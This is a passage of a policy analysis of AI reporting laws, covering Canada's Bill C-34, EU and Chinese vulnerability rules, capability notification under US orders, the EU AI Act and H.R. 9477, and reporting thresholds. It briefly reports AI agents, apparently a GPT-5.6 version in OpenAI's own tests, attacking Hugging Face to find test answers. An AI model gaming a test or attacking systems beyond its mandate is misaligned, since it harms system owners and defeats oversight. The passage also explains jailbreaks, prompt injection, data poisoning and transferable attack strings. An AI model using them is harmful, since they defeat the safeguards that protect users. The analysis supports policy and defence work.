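The government responded in June by introducing Bill C-34, which would not require chatbot companies to notify the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that companies would have to publish their criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics on the reports they make. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. According to GALA, a network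 of law firms, a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

British Columbia's attorney general said that the bill fell short, and in September the province sued OpenAI in California. She also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). As of 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left on C-34 and expected to turn to amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for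 amendments* (2026) predicts that disputes about age limits and hate speech will dominate.

Critics argue that even this bill would cause over-reporting. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against the bill, makes this case in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. He predicts that vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to send false positives to the police. This is the crying-wolf mechanism, but it applies only in part, because the bill as introduced sets no penalty for failing to report a dangerous user. His argument about surveillance is stronger, because a company can't interrupt every conversation in which someone expresses violent intent without scanning conversations for it.

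### Would suspicion work for AI?

People who seriously try to build a weapon with a chatbot's help are presumably very rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users make a serious attempt in a year. Software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 50,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then clear 99 percent of the innocent users and keep 80 of the 90 real cases, the developer reports 580 people, about one in seven of whom had made a serious attempt. Police could probably handle 580 reports, but a developer that faced a large fine for each missed case would have good reason to skip the review and send all 50,090.

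The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar point about incident reports in general, warning that overly broad definitions could obscure important signals. The forum represents OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers, who have a stake in the rules because they would have to file the reports, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

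Banks also have better evidence than AI developers. A bank's customer has moved or tried to move at least $5,000, whereas a chatbot user may have only typed a question. The bank has checked who its customer is and knows what the customer normally does. An AI developer may know only an email address, and people ask chatbots about many things they would never do. A novelist researching a plot and someone planning a poisoning could send the same first question. If applied to chatbots, the bank rule's third test, which covers unusual transactions with no reasonable explanation, would lead to reports on many people who were only curious.

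A mistaken report about a chatbot conversation also reveals more than a mistaken bank report. Bank records can be sensitive, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts. Al-Sibai recounts that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might send some to the police. Geist (2026) points out in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to report what users write to chatbots could spread to emails and stored documents. He would require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make, and would judge them on whether they followed their own process.

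OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The police may have saved the boy's life, but the farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in detention. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over what his client typed but not ChatGPT's replies. A reporting law could at least require companies to hand over both sides of the conversation, since a threat may read very differently if the chatbot was playing a part in a story.

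### A narrower trigger

A legislature could require a report only if a user makes a credible attempt to get help with a listed danger, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. An attempt would count as credible only if there were some evidence beyond the question itself. For example, the user might say that they have bought equipment, or keep disguising the same request after a filter has blocked it.

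| What the user does | General suspicion standard | Credible attempt at a listed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how a character in a novel might make nerve gas | Possibly report | No report |
| Disguises repeated requests for steps to grow a listed pathogen and describes equipment already bought | Report | Report |
| Describes scenes of gun violence, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly did | Probably report | No report |

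The last row shows a serious drawback, because a trigger limited to weapons of mass destruction would have missed the case that started the Canadian debate. Adding "any planned killing" to the list would cover that case but bring back most of the difficulty of judging intent. The two dangers may need separate rules, because local police can deal with a threat to a school but few could assess a conversation about pathogens. Reports of such conversations would have to go to a national agency with the right experts.

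The narrow trigger fits the evidence from banking better. It keeps the human judgement that makes suspicious activity reports more useful than automatic cash reports, but limits that judgement to a few subjects where investigators need to be alerted. It would work best if the law punished developers for failing to monitor or review conversations properly, not for missing cases that a reasonable reviewer might miss. No version would cover someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer, because no company sees the conversation.

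An AI safety agency would also need much less personal information than the police would. To learn whether safeguards work, it needs to know what the user asked for, how the developer noticed the attempt and which safeguard stopped it. The developer could report this without naming anyone, and send the user's identity only to the investigators who might have to find that person.

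## Reporting weaknesses when found or only when exploited

A developer can learn that a safeguard doesn't work from its own testers or an outside researcher, without any suspicious user being involved. Software companies have long learned this way about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system or steal data. Governments disagree about when a company must report a vulnerability to them. China requires a report soon after the company finds the flaw, while the European Union requires one only after an attacker has used it.

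### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that discover a vulnerability in their own network products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. This is a form of hazard reporting, because the duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish about a flaw before there is a patch.

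A ministry that gets reports this early can warn other organisations, but it also holds a growing list of unfixed flaws that could be used to break into systems. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, traced how the reports can reach China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain why hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the hackers could have found the flaws themselves and outsiders can't match attacks to reports.

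### The EU's exploitation trigger

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers practically all network-enabled products, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024). Article 14 requires manufacturers to report in stages on actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
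|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in May and learns in October that an attacker has used it therefore does not have to report it until October.

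The test for severe incidents can apply earlier. These incidents affect the security of a product and include attacks on the manufacturer's own development process. An incident qualifies if it is "capable of" putting malicious code into the product or a user's system. In the Act's example, an attacker slips malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The manufacturer would have to report this even if no customer had installed the update. Reporting other vulnerabilities and near misses is voluntary.

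Manufacturers must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw or a severe incident. If a manufacturer is too slow, the national response team that received the report can tell users instead.

These duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its reporting platform the same day. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a basic first version, in English only, that requires staff to fill in a web form by hand for each event. A manufacturer that picks the wrong country's response team may have to file again. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform still didn't accept voluntary reports, which are meant to cover unexploited flaws and near misses, in mid-October. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade on 20 October that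 changed, among other things, how companies add staff to their accounts.

It is too early to tell whether the reports have prevented any attacks. ENISA's first analysis of trends isn't due until September 2028. Reports from the first months may also understate the amount of exploitation, because manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before the start date.

### The dispute over unpatched flaws

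The European Commission's original proposal would have sent reports to ENISA. National governments wanted their own response teams to receive them, according to The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency*. The European Parliament sided with the Commission. Its lead negotiator, Nicola Danti, told Agence Europe that a European approach needed a strong reporting article that took account of ENISA's role.

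These officials disagreed about who should receive the reports but agreed that manufacturers should make them. Their reasoning, which remains in the Act's preamble, was that most products are sold across the EU, so a flaw that attackers are using in one country threatens the others. A response team that knows about the attacks can warn hospitals or power companies before the manufacturer has a patch.

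Many security researchers thought the proposal would make people less safe. In October 2023, 56 experts from companies and research groups signed an open letter, as did EFF, a digital rights group. The letter (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023) warned that dozens of government agencies would get a real-time database of unpatched software, which spies might use or thieves might steal. The proposal did not require full technical details, but the signatories argued that a skilled person can often reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. They also feared that manufacturers would be less willing to hear from outside researchers if each disclosure triggered government notifications.

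Governments have lost such secrets before. The US National Security Agency kept a tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. Someone published it in 2017, and criminals then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The tool came from the agency's own research, not from reports required by law, but a database of companies' reports could leak in the same way.

The letter asked legislators to delete the duty or make four changes. They fully accepted only one.

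| What the letter asked for | What the final Act does |
|---|---|
| Ban agencies from using reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack | The reporting articles contain no such ban |
| Require reports only once a patch or other mitigation is public | The first warning is still due within 24 hours, but the full description can wait for a fix |
| Exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research | Exempts them |
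| Use the international standard on vulnerability disclosure as the baseline | The reporting articles don't mention it |

Legislators also added ways to slow the spread of a report. The manufacturer files with one national team, which normally passes the report to the teams in every country where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances that team can hold the report back, for example if a fix is due shortly and sharing it at once would do more harm than good. ENISA normally sees the full report immediately, but in a few narrower cases it gets only an outline. HackerOne (2025), which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, asked that manufacturers be allowed to delay reports to ENISA on the same grounds that apply to national teams. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), adopted in December 2025, sets detailed conditions for delays.

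The Record doubted whether sending reports to national teams first would settle the worry about stockpiling. It probably doesn't, because for a product sold throughout the EU, the change affects who gets the reports first more than how many agencies eventually get them.

Still, requiring reports only after a flaw is exploited is a reasonable compromise for ordinary software. Until then, secrecy protects users while the manufacturer writes a patch. Once attackers are using the flaw, telling the government gives away much less, and other potential victims urgently need the warning. The compromise assumes that a patch is coming and that society can tolerate the first attack.

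### What is different about AI

Neither assumption is safe for the most dangerous AI weaknesses, which include jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned datasets. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email, that the agent follows as if its user had written it. A poisoned dataset is training data that someone has altered to make a model misbehave in certain circumstances.

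A software company can usually fix a vulnerability by correcting the faulty code. An AI developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but people often get around these measures by rewording their prompts. This would complicate the EU's deadlines, because the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. A filter that stops the known version of a jailbreak probably counts as mitigation, so the developer could file its final report while close variants still worked. If only a complete fix counted, the final report might never be due.

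A weakness can also transfer between models that share no code. In 2023 Zou and colleagues generated strings of text that got past the safeguards of small, openly available models, and found that the same strings worked on several companies' commercial chatbots, though much more often on some than on others. One developer's report could therefore help its competitors protect themselves. But if the report leaked, it could endanger all of their models, and the developer that filed it could fix only its own.

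Exploitation is also harder to establish for a jailbreak than for a break-in at a company, where there is a victim whose systems were entered without permission. A jailbreak test and a jailbreak attack can consist of exactly the same words. Suppose a developer searches its logs for a newly discovered jailbreak and finds 400 conversations that used it. Its own testers account for 300, another 80 look like the work of researchers or hobbyists, and 20 come from unknown people asking about pathogens. The 100 outsiders probably all broke the terms of service and so acted without permission, but few if any were malicious. A developer that had to report only on "reliable evidence" of a malicious actor could honestly conclude that it had none. To conclude otherwise, it would need evidence about individual users, and needing that kind of evidence also makes suspicion-based reporting difficult.

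The EU's wording also seems to assume that the attacker is a person. If AI agents looking for test answers, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, exploited a flaw in a product on the EU market, its manufacturer would have to decide whether they were a "malicious actor".

A poisoned dataset fits the EU's approach better. Altering a developer's training data attacks the way it makes its product, much like tampering with security updates. By the logic of the severe-incident test, if the altered data could make the product unsafe, the developer would have to report the attack on discovering it, even if no one had yet triggered the bad behaviour.

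A report about the first attack on a software flaw can still protect later victims, but the first serious misuse of a jailbreak could itself be a catastrophe.

### Telling other developers

Reports could also go to recipients other than governments. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI companies lack the routines software companies have for receiving flaw reports from outsiders. They propose a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect. They use "flaw" broadly so that the form can cover unsafe behaviour as well as security holes.

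The shared centre would directly address the problem of jailbreaks that transfer between models, since a researcher who finds one may not know which other models it works on. But the paper proposes better ways for outsiders to report, and its proposals wouldn't require developers to disclose what their own staff had found. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give users and other third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Those channels might not cover a flaw that has not yet caused an incident.

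Some developers already tell each other about flaws before anyone exploits them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, threats to their models' security, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. They began with a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their filters or test their own models.

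Little is public about how much the developers share. The forum reports that the agreement's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples or numbers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not in the pilot, systematically shared model failures with other companies. The forum hopes to add more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments, so for now an agency can't count on hearing about a weakness this way.

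### A trigger between the two

A law could require developers to report when they confirm that a method reliably defeats a safeguard they rely on to prevent a catastrophe, even if no one has misused the method. A safeguard with a known way around it is not much better than one that is switched off, and a nuclear plant would have to report a switched-off safeguard.

| Weakness | Report when found | Report when exploited | Report when it defeats a catastrophic-risk safeguard |
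|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on most requests, including ones about pathogens | Yes | Only with evidence of malicious use | Yes |
| A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A prompt injection that makes an email agent leak messages | Yes | Once an attacker uses it | Normally no |
| Poisoned data that makes a model ignore its safeguards | Yes | On discovery, if the EU's severe-incident test also applies | Yes, once the developer confirms the effect |

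This trigger would not cover the prompt injection, even though it could expose thousands of people's messages. A separate rule that requires reporting ordinary security flaws once they are exploited would therefore still be useful.

"Reliably" needs a definition, and the success rate per attempt would be misleading because users can try repeatedly. If a jailbreak works on 5 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who can try 20 times has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans users after three suspicious attempts, the chance falls to about 14 percent, though a banned user may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The law could therefore define "reliably" by how likely a determined user is to succeed before the developer stops them.

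The experts' objection to government databases is stronger here, because a list of working jailbreaks for weapons questions would be a very attractive target for theft. But the agency doesn't need the jailbreak, so the developer could report only which safeguard was beaten, how often the method works and what other protection remains. An official who doubted the report could watch a demonstration without keeping a copy of the method. Revealing that someone has beaten a model's filter tells attackers less than revealing that someone has broken a software product's security, since most attackers probably assume that filters can be beaten. Other developers need the details, and they could get them through a channel like the forum's.

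Any trigger based on finding a weakness also penalises testing, because the developer that tests most will have the most to report. Under the EU's rule, a company can test as much as it likes without creating a duty to report. A law that adopted the middle trigger would also have to require regular testing. It could start the deadline when a developer receives a credible report from outside, so that the developer couldn't postpone the duty by declining to confirm the flaw. A standard form like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would help to establish when the developer received the report.

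The forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. That could easily happen, since a developer that learned of a jailbreak from a competitor might test it on its own model, find that it works, and then have to report it. Exempting everything learned through the forum would be a mistake, because the agency would not hear about the weaknesses that affect the most models. It might be better to let the developers involved file one joint report and give them longer to do it.

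## Notifying governments of dangerous capabilities

A model can be dangerous even when all its safeguards work. For example, someone might steal the weights of a model that can break into power companies' control systems, or another company might soon build a similar model with weaker safeguards. A capability notification tells a government that tests have found such an ability, before anyone has used it to do harm. A developer could send one while the model is still in training, months before a harm trigger or a near-miss trigger would apply.

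### From a test result to a response

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) describes a process for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, designed after interviews with 66 experts. People can use dual-use capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, for good or harm. The process borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells those who can fix it before telling the public. A "finder" discovers the capability and reports it to a "coordinator", ideally a government office. The coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

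In one hypothetical scenario, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result and reports it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find and fix weak points in American infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

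This works only if the test is good enough to reveal the ability. Suppose the law requires a notice when a model succeeds at half of a set of practice intrusions. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts change the result. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would fall well short if it had one try at each intrusion, but with ten independent tries it would succeed at about 89 percent of them. If the law sets a score without specifying how many attempts and which tools testers must allow, a developer could choose test conditions that keep its model below that score.

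The threshold also has to be clear. Many of the experts complained, without prompting, that current definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expect that under vague definitions, companies will over-report if they fear liability and under-report if they fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections.

The notice needs a recipient that can understand it and keep it secret. The sender also needs a legal way to give it, which doesn't always exist. A tester who gets a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons could be prosecuted for receiving or mishandling them.

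Responding takes time, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can get ahead of a capability only if attackers don't yet know about it or can't get a model that has it. Once a developer has made the weights publicly downloadable, a notice is mostly too late.

### Compute triggers in the United States and Europe

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first US attempt to make AI companies notify the government of dangerous capabilities. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on their training of "dual-use foundation models", who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The order defined these models by capabilities such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

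In practice, though, the duty depended on computing power, and initially applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report even reassuring test results for models above these thresholds, but did not have to report alarming results for smaller models. The order also did not specify exactly what the reports should contain, as Kolt and colleagues pointed out.

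The order's legal basis was also weak. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier administrations had used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this section could support a complex, permanent reporting system. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.

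Article 52 of the EU's AI Act still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A model meets the condition if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

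A developer has to reserve the computers for such a training run in advance, so it will usually know that the model will cross the threshold before the model has any capabilities. That makes it very hard for a developer to avoid the duty to notify by not testing the model. It also means that the Commission learns from the notice only that a large model is coming. The Commission learns what the model can do through other duties. Article 55 obliges the developer to evaluate the model, and signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on its risks before release.

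The Act considers more than compute. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, including after a warning from its scientific panel.

### The capability clauses of H.R. 9477

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill with the near-miss clause limited to luck, would make the capability itself the trigger. Three of its clauses require a report within seven days:

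- capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research
- capabilities that could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise make or use

Each clause also has a condition about serious risk to national security or public safety. None excludes test results, which is sensible because developers find most capabilities through testing.

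The word "unprompted" leaves a gap in the research clause. Models normally do research because somebody asks them to. If "unprompted" means that nobody gave the model the task, the clause wouldn't cover a model that could do a year of AI research in a week whenever an engineer told it to. Perhaps the drafters meant that testers hadn't coaxed the model with special techniques, but the bill doesn't include that definition.

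The deadline also suits dangerous capabilities badly. It runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability doesn't occur on a particular day. Scores on a test of weapons capabilities may rise gradually over six versions of a model, and two honest developers could disagree about which version started the reporting period.

The bill is also slightly circular. It applies only to models and developers that the Commerce Department designates, and when designating models, the department must give particular weight to whether they have the capabilities that the bill makes reportable. Officials would need a rough idea of what a model could do before the law required anyone to tell them. The bill lets the department use "other thresholds", so the department could avoid the problem by first designating models by training compute and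 then asking about capabilities.

### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

The Trump administration has since addressed the subject without imposing a reporting duty. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

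Access can be better than a notice, because officials can test the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's account. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer that found its model could help design a pathogen would have no reason to use this process. The order also can't be read to authorise mandatory licensing.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework places no restrictions on open models after their release.

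In September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Internal controls and audits could improve testing, but a company could adopt them all without telling any official what its models can do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would be an opportunity to require companies to notify the government of dangerous capabilities.

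| Measure | What sets off the notice | What the government learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed from compute | That the model meets the condition | In force |
| H.R. 9477 | Knowing or reasonably believing that a covered model has a listed capability | A detailed description of the capability | Pending |
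| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's own choice | What officials find when they test the model | Voluntary |
| White House accord | The developer's own choice | What the company decides to share | Voluntary |

### What became of the 2024 proposals

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities as well as near misses, and that only developers that contributed information receive any from their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement adopted part of this idea. It covers dangerous capabilities and so far includes only member companies, but it still has no channel to governments.

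In a 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had pledged to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic tier of protection. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. DeepMind's commitment is much weaker because it wouldn't apply if the company believed its safeguards were adequate. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

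The United States still has no coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues wanted. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse, but it covers software flaws rather than model capabilities. The order does adopt their idea of using a dangerous capability for defence, by letting the government and developers choose trusted partners who get early access to strengthen infrastructure. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would come close to being a coordinator, with power to pass reports to other agencies, including intelligence agencies.

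### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the value of a notice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had made a breakthrough in cyber capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409 to this announcement. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

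Officials could read about the capability in the April announcement, two months before they restricted the models, so a lack of warning doesn't explain their abrupt response. A notice that only repeated the announcement would have added nothing. A more useful notice would have reached them before the announcement and included details too sensitive to publish, such as which systems the model could break into, how reliably it could do so, and how well Anthropic protected the weights. Given its pledge, Anthropic may have told officials some of this privately.

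OpenAI's experience later that month was closer to how a notice is supposed to work. The company told the government about GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials had approved a broad launch by 8 July. The private information clearly changed how the model was released, although nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm.

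It didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which a version of GPT-5.6 took part. The attack came from OpenAI's own tests, and the government's request concerned who outside the company could use the model. Knowing that a model is good at hacking doesn't help much unless someone also asks whether the developer can contain it.

Both companies announced their models' abilities themselves, so a mandatory notice would add most when a developer prefers not to disclose a model's abilities or keeps the model for its own use. California already requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and to send similar summaries about internal use to the state, normally every quarter. A company could use a model internally for most of a quarter before the state learned of it, whereas H.R. 9477 would give developers a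 week to notify the government.

### The incentive not to test

A duty to report only known dangers favours developers that know less about their models. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One pays biologists to spend two months testing whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and learns that it could. The other runs a short multiple-choice quiz and learns nothing. Under H.R. 9477, only the first company would have to report. The bill doesn't require either test. It allows inspection of a developer's records, which can uncover a hidden result but can't show what a test would have found if the developer never ran it.

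Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. But they also suggest that developers may be less willing to rush out a model at the expense of safety if outsiders will see the results. This second effect depends on developers being required to produce results.

The shutdown of Anthropic's models has probably made the problem worse, because a developer can now imagine losing its main product for weeks over a bad result. Previously, the likely consequence was paperwork, which gave developers little reason to avoid bad results.

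The incentive not to test a model varies by capability. Companies have strong commercial reasons to measure how well a model writes software or does research, and the skill at finding security flaws that comes with those abilities also sells well. Customers don't pay extra for a model that can explain how to spread a virus, so the incentive not to test is likely to be strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where good tests are also slow and expensive.

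The obvious remedy is to require the tests as well. The EU does this by requiring developers to evaluate models that exceed a compute threshold, which can be applied without testing the model. An American law could likewise require developers to run specified evaluations on any model above a compute threshold, before release and before extensive internal use, and to report the results whether they were good or bad. A missing report would then be a violation that an agency could detect.

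Even required tests can be weak. O'Brien and colleagues propose funding government evaluators who could run tests themselves or oversee the company's. The access that developers give under Executive Order 14409 shows that this is practical, at least for cyber capabilities. Without some requirement of this kind, the capability clauses in H.R. 9477 could reduce the testing they depend on.

### Thresholds that go out of date

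De Mooy calls compute a screen, not a definition of risk. Developers can keep a training run just below the threshold, more efficient methods produce the same ability with less compute, and additional training that takes little compute can change what a finished model can do. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in three years with about 4 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold.

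Capability thresholds go out of date in the opposite way. The first report of a model that can find serious software flaws gives the government new information. Once every leading model can do this, H.R. 9477 would still require a report for each new covered model, but the government would learn nothing new from these reports. The law could instead require notice only when a model can do materially more than any model already reported. Developers would then need to know what their competitors had reported, so the agency would have to publish the highest capability level reported so far or disclose it to them in confidence.

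De Mooy proposes using compute or another simple measure to decide which models need attention, combining it with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for changes after training, and giving an agency authority to update the criteria. She also thinks the government could publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, which developers need to know to comply, while keeping its tests classified. Export rules long worked this way, with the government publishing limits on encryption strength and keeping its assessment methods secret.

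### Dangerous information and agencies with nothing to do

Anyone who reads a notice about a weapons capability learns which company's model weights are worth stealing. H.R. 9477 would exempt reports from public records laws, but it would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Kolt and colleagues propose giving each recipient only the information it needs, so a biosecurity agency might learn about a biological capability while other departments did not. The first notice could be very short, stating the type of capability, how the developer tested for it and who has access to the model. Officials who needed the dangerous details could examine them at the company.

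A harder objection to answer is that officials may have nothing useful to do with a notice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring reports doesn't create the capacity to respond to them. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the Trump administration had done no preparatory work, hired no experts, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concludes that reporting should be mandatory and should come with well-defined government response capabilities.

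Governments can respond to a dangerous capability in some ways that require no power over the developer. O'Brien and colleagues list several, including asking companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous new sequences, checking whether the electricity grid can withstand more frequent attacks, and warning allied governments. These responses are the best argument for early notice, because they take months and don't depend on stopping the model.

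Stopping a model is legally harder. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required approval before release without statutory authority. The Commerce Department then found a statutory power in export controls, but these are an imprecise tool, and De Mooy complains that developers have no published criteria to meet and no defined way to appeal.

H.R. 9477 bars governments from using a report to regulate the company that filed it, a protection meant to reassure developers. But it lets any agency use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security, and officials could easily justify another shutdown on those grounds. Developers who fear that outcome might test their next models less thoroughly. Congress could reduce that fear by specifying what actions a notice can lead to and by requiring that any restriction come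 with a time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal.

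## How thresholds determine the number and quality of reports

Whatever an AI law asks developers to report, from near misses to new capabilities, some of the reports will turn out not to matter, and officials who read those have less time for the rest. A higher threshold reduces the reading but makes it likelier that a serious warning never arrives. One way to measure this trade-off is precision, the share of filed reports that concern a danger that matters:

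precision = important events reported ÷ (important events reported + unimportant events reported)

The formula leaves out important events that nobody reports, so a trigger can have high precision and still miss most of what the agency needs to know.

### A broad trigger and a narrow one

Suppose AI developers have 10,000 events a year that a law might cover, from failed commands to sandbox escapes, and ten of them reveal a significant danger. These figures are invented for illustration.

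| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of important events reported | 90% | 30% |
| Share of other events reported | 5% | 0.1% |
| Total reports | About 509 | About 13 |
| Important events among them | 9 | 3 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 23% |
| Important events missed | 1 | 7 |
| Reading time at 20 hours a report | About 10,200 hours | About 260 hours |

A full-time reviewer works about 1,750 hours a year, so the agency would need about six reviewers for the broad trigger. One reviewer could finish a year's reports from the narrow trigger in less than two months.

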